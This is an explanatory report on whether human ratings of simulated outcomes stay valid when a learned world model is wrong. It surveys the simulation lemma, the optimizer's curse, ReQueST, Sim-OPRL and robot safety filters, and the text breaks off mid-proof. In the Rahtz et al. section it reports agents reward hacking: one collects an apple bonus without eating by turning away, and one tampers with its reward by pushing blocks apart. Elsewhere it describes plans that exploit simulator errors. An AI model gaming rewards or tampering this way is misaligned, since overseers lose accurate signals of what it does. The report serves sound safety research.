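# Do human evaluations of simulated outcomes transfer when the simulator is wrong?

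## What it means for a judgment to transfer

People often have to judge outcomes that exist only in simulation. Pilots rehearse an engine failure in a flight simulator, patients look at a computer-made picture of their face after an operation before they have it, and engineers watch generated video of a robot in a kitchen it has never entered. In this report, a *simulator* is anything that produces a predicted outcome for a person to judge. Every simulator is wrong about something, and a judgment *transfers* if it is still correct for the real outcome or the real decision.

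Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. The robot follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing its actions. The engineers have a *world model*, a simulator learned from data that predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. They use it to simulate one delivery and make a video of it. A run of a policy or plan, in a simulator or in reality, is called a *rollout*. The ward manager watches the video and gives her opinion.

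### What the person is judging

A person watching a simulated film of a robot may be rating an outcome. In the film, the robot brakes for a trolley and two bottles break on the floor. She calls that a nuisance, and would call a collision with a patient a disaster. Her rating is correct if she would rate the same event the same way in a real corridor. It doesn't matter whether the robot would really have braked there, because the film only shows her a situation to rate. An outcome rating can therefore be correct even when the simulator is badly wrong. Engineers can also use such ratings to fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the score a person would give to a situation or rollout, and later apply it to outcomes from a better simulator.

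She may instead be comparing two policies, one that takes the public corridor and one that goes round by the service lift. The comparison depends on how often each policy leads to broken bottles and how often to injured patients, and those frequencies come from the simulator. But she only needs to know which policy is better. If the simulated floor has too much grip, both policies look better than they are, and the better one may still look better.

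An evaluator may instead be deciding whether a plan is safe enough to carry out. She then compares the predicted risk with a fixed limit, so the simulator's error can't cancel out as it can when she compares two plans. Her judgment also tends to depend on rare events, and the training data may contain few of them. Regulators face this problem when they approve an airliner based partly on how pilots respond in a simulator, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

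Outcome ratings can include the rater's own predictions, although the broken bottles example suggests otherwise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Judged only by what happens in the clips, the first car does better because it hasn't hit anything yet. Most people would presumably still prefer the second clip, because they expect the first car to crash. Their rating then depends on a prediction that can be wrong, just as a simulator's can. A *foresight rating* is given before the rater sees the consequences, and a *hindsight rating* is given after the rater is shown real or simulated consequences.

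People seem to rate decisions as well as results. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) compares a model of preference that adds up the rewards inside a clip with one that measures how far the clip's decisions fall short of the best available, and the second fits human preferences better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues brought people's choices close to either standard by showing them the relevant totals or by training them. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some standards in some settings, and in a follow-up experiment the training did not carry over to a new domain. Anyone who collects ratings of simulated clips therefore needs to know which question the raters answered. Judging whether a clip ended well requires little of the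 simulator, while judging whether the robot chose well also depends on the rater's beliefs about what else could have happened.

### Two sources of error

A verdict on a simulated plan can go wrong because the outcomes are wrong or because the person's response to them is. *Simulator error* is the difference between the outcomes a simulator predicts and those that occur. *Judgment error* is the difference between how a person rates a simulated outcome and how that person would rate the same outcome if it were real and fully understood. Call the ratings she actually gives "given values" and the ratings she would give with full understanding "true values". The total error then splits in two:

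total error = (given values on simulated outcomes) − (true values on real outcomes)

= [(true values on simulated outcomes) − (true values on real outcomes)] + [(given values on simulated outcomes) − (true values on simulated outcomes)]

The first bracket is simulator error, expressed in units of value: same values, wrong outcomes. The second is judgment error: same outcomes, wrong values.

Suppose a successful delivery is worth +1 to the manager and an accident −100. In the simulator, one delivery in 1,000 ends in an accident, so the plan is worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899. In reality, one in 50 does, so the plan is worth 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, and leaving the robot unused, which is worth 0, would be better. The manager rated each outcome correctly and her values have not changed, so the whole error of 1.919 comes from the simulator. The plan is worthwhile only if fewer than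 one delivery in 101 ends in an accident, and she could not have found out whether the real accident rate was below that threshold by thinking more carefully about how bad an accident is.

She may also misjudge the accidents themselves. If she rates them −50 because they look bloodless in the simulation, the simulated plan's value rises to 0.949, and her judgment error appears to be only 0.05. At the real accident rate, the same misjudgment would add 1.00 to the plan's value. The error looks small in the simulation because accidents there are so rare. The two errors interact, so a small judgment error on simulated outcomes does not prove sound judgment on real ones.

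Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, come close to isolating simulator error by holding the values fixed. They studied programs that plan a robot arm's movements by using a world model to predict the results. No person rated the outcomes. The score was a computed distance between an outcome and a picture of the goal, and a physics program stood in for reality. On a set of manipulation tasks called Metaworld, they applied the same score to the outcomes that occurred and to the outcomes the world model had predicted. A random success scored better than a random failure 94% of the time on actual outcomes but only 54% of the time on predicted ones, where chance is 50%.

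Watching more simulated rollouts does not reveal whether the simulator is wrong. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a case in which an action's real probability of success can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the supplied world model shows it failing every time. The simulated rollouts are identical whatever the real probability is, so evidence about simulator error has to come from outside the simulator.

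That evidence matters most when the risk is very small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. For ordinary risks the correction is trivial and might change 10% to 10.001%. Ord and colleagues don't require a model to be correct, only *adequate*, meaning that it predicts the relevant features at the required precision. By that standard, the same simulator may be adequate for choosing between two corridors but not for clearing a robot to use either.

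### How small errors add up

Simulators often look accurate one step at a time. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning (the field in which programs learn policies from rewards), bounds how much small errors at each step can change a policy's expected total reward.

Suppose a simulated rollout and a real one start in the same situation and last H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The *total variation distance* between two predictions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the simulator's prediction of the next situation is within a distance e of the truth for every situation and action, then for any policy, the expected total reward in the simulator differs from the real one by at most e × H(H − 1)/2.

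We can show this by running the simulator and reality side by side, with their random events matched as closely as possible. At each step, they diverge with probability at most e. If steps are numbered from 0, there are t chances to diverge before the reward at step t, so the probability that they have diverged by then is at most t × e. Their rewards are the same until they diverge and differ by at most 1 afterward, so the expected reward at step t differs by at most t × e. Summed over all H steps, the difference in expected total reward is at most e × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = e × H(H − 1)/2.

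If the simulator is never off by more than one percentage point on any single step (e = 0.01), the limit on the error is 1.9 out of a possible 20 for a 20-step rollout and 49.5 out of 100 for a 100-step rollout. Making the rollout five times longer makes the possible error 26 times larger.

These figures are slightly too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument keeps adding error for separation after the two rollouts have separated. Their corrected limits are 1.79 for 20 steps and 36.6 for 100, and these can't be lowered further. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs. In the simulator it never stops, but in reality it has a 1% chance at each step of stopping for good. Over 100 steps the simulated machine earns 100 and the real one earns 63.4 on average, so the gap equals the 100-step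 limit.

Lobel and Parr also include errors in the reward, which correspond to a person misrating each step. A misrating of up to 0.01 per step adds at most 0.01 × H to the total error, or 1 point over 100 steps, compared with 49.5 points from a simulator error of the same nominal size. The error from wrong ratings grows in proportion to the plan's length, while the error from wrong predictions can grow with its square, because each wrong prediction changes the starting point of every later step. On long plans, improving the rater may therefore reduce the total error much less than improving the simulator.

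The lemma assumes that the error is at its maximum everywhere and always pushes in the same direction. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) drops the first assumption and averages the error over the situations the policy visits in the simulator, so mistakes about the hospital's car park don't matter if the robot never goes there. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static mispredicts most of the picture but still gives the exact value of every policy. They also warn that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average but fail on the one crucial transition that a policy learns to seek out.

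Much therefore depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the data behind a simulator, or the outcomes people have labelled, include the situations that arise in use. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage with a "concentrability coefficient", which multiplies the simulator's share of the error in the paper's performance guarantee. The coefficient compares a model's error in the situations the best policy visits with its error on the recorded data. It is at most the greatest ratio between how often the best policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. If the best delivery route spends 10% of its time in a crowded lobby that makes up 0.1% of the recordings, that ratio is at least 100, and good average accuracy on the recordings guarantees very little about the simulator's accuracy on that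 route.

### When a ranking survives

A simulator can misstate the values of two plans and still rank them correctly, because the errors affect the ranking only through their difference. Suppose plan A is better than plan B in reality. The simulator ranks A above B exactly when the real gap in value between them is larger than the error on B minus the error on A.

An inaccurate simulator can lead to a correct comparison but a wrong safety judgment, or the reverse. Suppose plan A is really worth −0.4 and plan B −0.8. A simulator that overstates A by 0.9 and B by 1.0 shows them at 0.5 and 0.2. The manager correctly picks A over B, but she is wrong to think either is worth carrying out. A second, more accurate simulator gets A exactly right and overstates B by 0.5, so it shows them at −0.4 and −0.3. She then correctly rejects both plans but believes B is the better one.

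The manager does not know the errors. If she knows only that none exceeds some limit b, a simulated gap of more than 2b guarantees that the simulated order is correct. With the tight version of the lemma and e = 0.01, this gap is about 3.6 points out of 20 for a 20-step plan and 73 out of 100 for a 100-step plan. Few real choices have gaps that large. Comparisons that transfer over long horizons mostly do so because the plans share their errors, which a worst-case limit cannot take into account.

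There is evidence that plans often share the same prediction error. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, trained world models further in 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, then checked which plans the models picked. They too used a physics program in place of reality, and they used computed distances to a goal instead of human ratings. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only 7. On one block-moving task, the error fell by 23%, and the model changed its pick in 80% of situations, for the better in 13% and for the worse in 16%, with the rest ties. The training had mostly removed error that was common to all the plans. Lu and colleagues also isolate the part of the error that can change how plans rank. They prove that when the gap between the top two plans is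 more than twice that part, the model picks the best plan by the score it uses.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) offers a test for whether a world model is fit to plan with. A model can fail the test because its error is too large, because the planner has moved too far from the training data, or because the predicted gain is too small. A small predicted gain is therefore itself a reason for distrust.

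### Choosing from many plans

A person or a program usually searches through many simulated plans and proposes the one that looks best, and this selection introduces its own error. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The plan with the highest estimate, called the pick, has an estimate at least as high as the truly best plan's and a true value no higher. Its estimate therefore overstates its value by at least as much as the truly best plan's estimate does. Because the estimates are unbiased, the overstatement on the truly best plan averages zero, so the overstatement on the pick averages zero or more.

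The size of the effect depends on the number of plans. Suppose all of them are equally good and the prediction errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The best-looking of 3 plans is then overstated by 0.85 on average, the best-looking of 10 by about 1.54 and the best-looking of 100 by about 2.5. Real differences between plans reduce the effect. In an example from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the article, three plans lie one standard deviation apart in true value. The expected overstatement is 0.54, and the best plan looks best 73% of the time. When the plans are three standard deviations apart, the expected overstatement is 0.07 and the best plan looks best 98% of the time. Shared errors also reduce the effect, since an error that lifts every plan gives none of them an advantage.

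When the plans are equally good, picking the one with the luckiest prediction does not make the choice worse, but it does distort the judgment of whether that plan is safe. Suppose 100 delivery plans are each worth −0.5, and the predictions are unbiased, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.4. The plan with the highest prediction reaches the manager and looks as if it were worth about +0.5, so she approves a plan that loses value.

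Errors in learned simulators are worse than random noise because they concentrate where training data are sparse. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, notes that maximizing the predicted score leads the planner to favor candidates that the model overvalues, typically ones its data do not cover. The result is *model exploitation*, in which a policy or plan scores well because it relies on the simulator's mistakes. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a maze in which one simulated rollout reaches the goal in seven steps and another reaches it in three by passing through a wall. Someone asked which rollout does the task better may well choose the impossible one, and that preference rewards the simulator's mistake even though nothing is wrong with the person's values.

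*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when their true ranking is strictly the reverse. It proves that if the set of policies is rich enough to allow small adjustments in every direction, a world model either ranks all of them in their true order or reverses at least one pair, except for models in which every policy has the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not rule out reversals. However, the theorem only shows that a reversed pair exists. The two policies may differ very slightly, and they may not be the ones a person is comparing.

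The same work therefore gives a condition that rules out *large* reversals, in which one member of a pair scores higher in the simulator by more than a chosen tolerance and the other scores higher in reality by more than that tolerance. With rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 point and a per-step error of 0.01, large reversals are impossible if the planner looks no more than about 11 steps ahead. Reducing the per-step error to 0.001 raises that limit to about 33 steps.

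The usual defence is *pessimism*, which means scoring a plan lower where the simulator is uncertain about its results. Smith and Winkler recommend a similar approach for decision analysts, who should treat each estimate sceptically and use Bayesian methods to adjust it based on what was plausible beforehand. In extreme cases, it is better not to use the simulator to choose at all. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved recorded demonstrations that matched the task. Using the world model to choose among them solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging the nearest ones without the model solved 127.

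Pessimism keeps plans close to what the data already contain, which gives up some of the reason for having a simulator. It also needs a way to detect uncertainty. Lu and colleagues train three copies of a world model, average their scores and subtract a penalty where the copies disagree. This raised success on one simulated pushing task from 89.6% to 92.0%. But the copies learn from the same data, and a mistake all three share produces no disagreement to penalize.

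## Learning rewards from imagined behaviour: ReQueST

Staying close to recorded data is a particular problem for learning about accidents, because safe recordings contain no crashes for people to rate. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way around this called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A world model produces an imagined crash, a person labels it as bad, and the agent learns to avoid crashes without having had one. Because the agent learns about danger from judgments of simulated outcomes, a wrong simulator could mislead it badly.

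### How the method works

Engineers first train a world model on unrated recordings of the environment. These recordings can show random movements or, more safely, careful demonstrations by people.

A program then composes short imagined rollouts for a person to label. In the 2019 version, she labels each step "good", "unsafe" or "neutral", and the engineers assign each label a fixed number of points. A reward model learns to predict the labels. The program uses the updated reward model to compose new rollouts for her to label, and the cycle repeats until she is satisfied with what the reward model treats as good and bad.

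The agent acts only after the reward model has been trained, and it plans by *model predictive control*. It uses the world model to predict the results of many action sequences from its present situation, and adds up the points that the reward model gives each one. It carries out the beginning of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. The world model is therefore used both to make the pictures that people label and to predict the results of the agent's actions, and the same mistake can be harmless in one use and dangerous in the other.

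Random rollouts would waste much of the person's time, so the program composes four kinds:

- Rollouts that maximise predicted reward expose anything the reward model has wrongly learned to like, and the person can mark it down before an agent exploits it.
- Rollouts that minimise predicted reward supply the crashes and other unsafe events that recordings seldom contain.
- Rollouts that maximise uncertainty show behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
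- Rollouts that maximise novelty lie as far as possible from everything the person has already labelled.

In a car-racing video game, the reward-minimising rollouts showed the car leaving the road as fast as it could. Dropping these queries hurt performance in the game more than dropping any other kind.

A search for extreme rollouts can easily end in nonsense. The program therefore looks for the rollout τ that maximises

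J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J(τ) measures how well the rollout serves its purpose, for instance how novel it is, and p(τ) is the probability that the learned models assign to it. The number λ sets how much realism counts. At λ = 0 the rollout may break the world model's rules, while λ = ∞ forces every step to follow from the world model's prediction. The best value depended on the task. In the racing game, fully realistic queries worked best, and Reddy and colleagues note that strange images can be hard for a person to interpret. In a test with handwritten digits, where the training digits differed from the test digits, an intermediate value worked best.

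### The 2019 tests: synthetic labels and a new starting point

All the labels in the 2019 experiments came from a synthetic oracle, a program that applied the true reward function, so the experiments could not measure errors in human judgment.

The clearest result comes from a navigation task on a square map with a goal and a trap. During training the agent starts in the lower left corner, near the goal, but in the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get past the trap. Methods that learn only from the agent's behaviour during training rarely encounter the trap, and their agents failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of test runs, according to a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy,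 2019).

ReQueST's advantage depended on the agent starting from a new place in testing. When the agent started in the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Imagined outcomes helped because they covered places that real training runs missed.

The navigation task is weak evidence about learned simulators, because Reddy and colleagues wrote its rules of motion by hand. It does show that a label can be correct even when the simulated motion is impossible. Each query showed the agent jumping from its starting corner to another position in a single step. The agent's top speed was 0.01 per step, so reaching the opposite corner of the unit square would have taken at least 141 steps. The labels were still correct because they depended only on whether the final position was in the trap. Impossible jumps were necessary,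 since a one-step query that obeyed the speed limit could not have reached the trap.

The racing game did use a learned world model, and ReQueST again beat the methods that learned from driving in the actual game. ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, while theirs stayed below 1,000. But the starting conditions were the same in training and testing, and the labels were still synthetic.

### Contractors, apples and a cliff

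*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced human labels. Its "real" environment was a three-dimensional video game, which the agent saw through a low-resolution first-person camera. The agent's task was to eat three apples, two in the open and one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge, while in the other, the agent had to avoid touching two red blocks. The distance between the blocks set the reward that an ordinary learning agent would receive, so moving them meant tampering with that reward.

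Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the game. They were told to go everywhere and try everything without falling or touching a block. Rahtz and colleagues trained the world model on about 15,000 of these runs.

The labels took only 10 person-hours. They were *reward sketches*, curves that a contractor drew with a mouse alongside a short video to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The contractor drew 0 if no apple was in view and higher values as an apple came closer, up to 10. If the agent got too close to the edge or a block, the curve had to drop at once to −10. The first round covered 500 clips of random imagined behaviour. The second covered 200 clips that a program had composed for high or low predicted reward, so this version used only two of the four original query types.

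Sketches carried much more information than simple labels. When contractors used only the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the agent ate barely one apple per run. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so there were almost no examples of "good".

In the cliff game, the agent trained from sketches ate about two of the three apples. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half its runs. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error from the game's true rewards, ate all three. But even in the best case, it fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning.

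Every unsafe event in ReQueST's training was a mistake by a contractor exploring the game, so that last figure shows that people fall off cliffs less often than an untrained agent does. It doesn't measure how well the labels transferred. The trained agent's later behaviour in the game is better evidence for the labels. It made very few safety errors in the cliff version but touched the blocks more often, especially in the smallest arena, where they were hard to avoid. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart and barely tried to get the apples.

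The contractors' instructions put avoiding the hazards above eating apples, but the agent's rewards did not fully preserve that priority. The sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, so an agent that followed them would have stood beside one indefinitely. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added an automatic bonus of 100 points for eating an apple, while the worst sketch subtracted one point per step. A plan that touched a block for ten steps and then ate an apple would still have earned a high total reward. The agent also collected the bonus without eating, by approaching an apple and turning sharply away so that the apple vanished from view. In the 2019 racing game, Reddy and colleagues also chose the relative weights, giving 10 points for a new patch of road and subtracting 1 for leaving the road. In both versions, people or their stand-ins said which outcomes were bad, but engineers largely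 decided how much those judgements counted.

### What happened when the simulator was wrong

The 2022 world model made obvious mistakes. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long rollouts sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were not visible in the first frame, the model put them in arbitrary places.

A block that exists only in the simulation does little damage to the labels, because a contractor who draws −10 when the agent walks up to it still trains the reward model to score red blocks low. In planning, the same error could make the agent steer around empty floor and into the real block. Rahtz and colleagues dealt with this by changing the game so that the agent always started facing the centre, with the blocks in view. Their results don't show how the agent would have coped with blocks it hadn't yet seen.

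Blurred pictures were a bigger problem for the contractors, who struggled to judge distances consistently. Their instructions were to treat half-visible apples as absent and to draw a reward of 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening. This was the opposite of pessimism, because an unrecognisable future scored better than one that ended near the cliff.

The world model's training data included some falls and collisions because the contractors made mistakes. In the most striking test, Rahtz and colleagues removed every run that contained a fall or collision, trained a new world model, collected new sketches of its rollouts and trained new reward models on them. The agent still learned to avoid the cliff, and its safety in the game did not change significantly.

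One likely reason that such a large simulator error, leaving out the accident entirely, did so little harm is that the contractors labelled *near-unsafe states* as well as accidents. States where the agent was too close to the edge received −10, and careful explorers had recorded plenty of views of a nearby edge. The reward model only had to recognise such a view. The plan had then already lost points, so it mattered less whether the simulator went on to show a fall, a blur or the agent walking through the air.

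The agent also replanned from real observations more than once a second. It considered 128 action sequences of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, and then fed what it had observed back into the world model before planning again. A full run lasted 900 steps, or about 15 seconds of play.

The tight version of the simulation lemma shows roughly how much this can help. With an error of 0.01 per step, as before, the predicted total for an uninterrupted 900-step rollout can be wrong by about 800 points out of 900. For a 50-step rollout the limit is 10.5 points out of 50, so the errors across all 18 stretches of a run would add up to at most 189. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured the game's per-step error in this form. They also make the planner look slightly better than it was, because it chose each sequence by its predicted score over 100 steps,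 not just the 50 it carried out.

Replanning can't undo a fatal mistake made within those 50 steps. It was also slow, taking about 15 minutes for a 15-second run with 50 machines working in parallel. The game paused while the agent planned, which a moving robot could not always do.

Rahtz and colleagues write that one could in principle decide whether a finished agent is safe by watching it in the learned simulation, but they did not think their simulator was good enough for this. The simulation would have to stay coherent for a whole run and match the real environment closely, and theirs did neither. It was still adequate for collecting labels and planning a second or two ahead.

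The researchers had trouble judging the reward model without using the real game. Its accuracy on sketches held back for testing was a poor guide to how well the agent would do, so they chose the reward model's settings by trying agents out in the "real" environment. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world application. The count of unsafe events in training includes only the contractors' slips, not any accidents in those trials. The low number of errors after training is also partly due to choosing settings that worked in that same game.

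### Accidents without a warning

A cliff edge is visible before anyone falls off it, so people can label near-unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and then it can't be saved. This leaves hardly any near-unsafe states to label, so the simulator has to simulate the accident itself accurately.

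Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the world model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises to porcelain. Alternatively, the agent might stay so close to successful behaviour, carrying the cup with its gripper closed, that it never needs to know much about dropping it. The second approach fails when the hazard lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did. ReQueST also relies on people recognising danger, and the researchers warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering that people cannot recognise.

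Later work on robots suggests that safe recordings are often not enough. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies safety filters, which override a robot's action when a world model predicts that it will lead to failure. In one example, the world model's training data never showed a simulated car entering a danger zone. For actions that would take the car into the zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead. Labelling the danger zone is of little use if the simulator never shows the car entering it.

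Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Without a filter, the arm failed in 41% of runs. A filter trained only on successes cut that to 28%, and one trained on both successes and failures did no better, at 30%. When Seo and colleagues made the second filter treat unfamiliar predictions as dangerous, the failure rate fell to 20%, but more runs were left unfinished.

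These results don't directly contradict the cliff experiment, because no person rated imagined outcomes and a toppling block probably gives less warning than a cliff edge. But they make it risky to generalise from the apple game. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the recordings should include past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier.

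### From video games to physical robots

Kazantzidis and colleagues built a direct successor to ReQueST. In their method, a person drives around inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and crashes on purpose. This replaces ReQueST's search for informative rollouts, which is slow and keeps the person waiting. A person then compares pairs of clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe. Preferences based on safety count for more in training than those based on speed. In their experiments, these safety judgments could make the agent safer, though sometimes it performed worse.

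They used real people throughout, for a reason that is also relevant to the 2019 results. They argue that a game's built-in reward function describes the real game, not the imagined one. A synthetic oracle therefore can't replace a person looking at imagined clips. Their tests took place in a car-racing game, so they didn't show whether the results would hold on physical hardware.

ReQueST does not seem to have made that step, but parts of the method have. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) used a safety filter on a real robot arm handling an open bag of sweets. The researchers recorded 1,300 real runs, including 150 in which the robot spilled sweets on the table, and labelled the visible failures by hand. Spilling sweets does little harm, so they could cause the accident and film it. Because the labels described real events, a hallucination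 could not have misled the labeller, but this only works for accidents that someone is willing to stage.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) extends the idea behind replanning. ReQueST's agent takes a new observation, discards its old prediction and plans again. The newer filter also tracks its past prediction errors, uses them to estimate a range of situations the robot might be in, and judges safety by the worst of them. This reduced failures in simulation and on hardware despite an incorrect world model.

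*Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a physical test of human judgments of simulated outcomes. Guo and colleagues used a video world model of a robot arm to generate 400 imagined attempts at each task, and people picked out 25 to 50 that looked successful. The robot's policy was then trained to copy the actions in those clips, without a reward model or planning. This training raised a real arm's success rate on tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions from 38.7% to 83.4%.

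The simulator's errors mattered little for those tasks. It handled collisions, sliding and rotation poorly, and it understated how often the robot would succeed. But the robot's main difficulty was understanding its instructions, and a video can show an arm reaching for the correct object even if it gets the physics of the grip wrong. Guo and colleagues don't expect their model to be accurate enough to improve the robot's handling of instructions it already follows. They did not test safety, where the person may need to see the collisions and sliding that the simulator handles poorly.

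## Comparing simulated rollouts: Sim-OPRL and RENEW

ReQueST's contractors had to score every moment of a clip. In most methods that learn from human feedback, a person has the easier task of choosing the better of two rollouts. If both rollouts come from a learned world model, its mistakes can affect which pairs the person sees, how she answers and how well the resulting policy works in reality.

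### From choices to rewards

Engineers need an assumption about how people choose before they can turn choices into a reward model. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each rollout τ a total reward R(τ) and assumes that a person prefers rollout 1 to rollout 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R(τ₁)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)]))

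If the totals are equal, she picks each rollout half the time. If rollout 1 is ahead by 1 point, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by 3 points, she picks it 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding 10 points to every rollout doesn't affect the comparisons. The hospital manager's comparisons may therefore show that the public corridor is better than the service lift, but not whether either is better than leaving the robot unused. To learn that, she has to compare some deliveries with rollouts in which the robot stays in the pharmacy.

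Comparisons also reveal little about the size of a large difference. If the manager always prefers a broken bottle to an injured patient, her choices will look almost the same whether she considers the injury 10 times or 1,000 times as bad. But the value of a delivery plan depends heavily on that number. Kazantzidis and colleagues add some of the missing information by hand. In one of their examples, the reward model is trained to predict a preference with 100% probability if it is based on safety, and with 75% probability otherwise. A 75% target corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 points between the two rollouts, while a 100% target pushes them as far apart as the training allows. Engineers therefore decide how much safety counts, as in ReQueST.

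Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, drew their pairs of rollouts from a learned world model. Their method, MoP-RL, plans by simulating many action sequences, keeping the best and generating new variations on them. Early attempts perform poorly and later ones do better, so planning produces varied rollouts to compare without extra simulation.

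On a simple maze with 60 comparisons, MoP-RL's agent reached the goal every time after 30 practice runs in the environment. PEBBLE, a method without a world model, needed 200. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to train its world model, while PEBBLE's warm-up took 150. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same world model could serve many people with different preferences. On these numbers, MoP-RL would then need fewer runs in total from the sixth person onward. Its advantage was clearer when the agent saw the maze only as an image. MoP-RL then succeeded in 25% of tests, or 69% with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded despite far more practice.

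A program with access to the true reward made all the choices in these experiments. It never made a mistake, and it skipped pairs that were too close to call. Liu and colleagues left a study with real users for later.

### How Sim-OPRL chooses its questions

MoP-RL's agent still practises in the real environment between rounds of questions, which would be unacceptable if it were choosing treatments for patients in intensive care. Pace and colleagues presented Sim-OPRL at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. It is an *offline* method, meaning that it learns about the environment only from existing recordings. An older offline method, OPRL, shows people pairs of those recordings. Sim-OPRL shows them simulated rollouts instead, as follows:

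1. The program trains five world models on different random samples of the recordings. Where they disagree about the result of an action, it treats the result as uncertain.
2. It trains five reward models on the comparisons collected so far.
3. For each reward model, it finds the policy that would be best if that reward model were right, subtracting points wherever the world models disagree.
4. It simulates ten rollouts of each of these policies and shows a person the pair on which the reward models disagree most.
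5. It adds her answer to the comparisons and returns to step 2.

When the questions run out, the program looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

predicted reward − λ_R × (disagreement about rewards) − λ_T × (disagreement about dynamics)

where "dynamics" means how situations change in response to actions, and the numbers λ_R and λ_T set the strength of the penalties.

While choosing questions, the program is optimistic about rewards, since it considers any policy that at least one reward model rates as the best. It is pessimistic about dynamics throughout. It treats the two differently because a person's preferences can settle only the uncertainty about rewards. A doctor can say whether she would rather see a patient breathing unaided with low blood pressure or on a ventilator with normal blood pressure, but her preference is not evidence of what an untried combination of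 drugs would do. Once the program has to commit to a policy, it can no longer ask about rewards, so it becomes pessimistic about those too.

A five-situation example from Pace and colleagues shows why simulated pairs can be more useful than recorded ones. All 40 recordings pass through a harmful situation, so when a person compares two of them, the harm largely cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. The world model can join pieces of different recordings into a route that avoids the harm, and comparing this route with a harmful one directly reveals the harm. Sim-OPRL needed 4 comparisons to find a good policy, while OPRL needed about 30.

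### What more comparisons can fix

Pace and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse Sim-OPRL's policy can be than the best possible one. The argument starts from pessimism. If the penalties are large enough, no policy's pessimistic score is higher than its real value. Since the program picks the policy with the highest pessimistic score,

real value of the pick ≥ pessimistic score of the pick ≥ pessimistic score of the best policy

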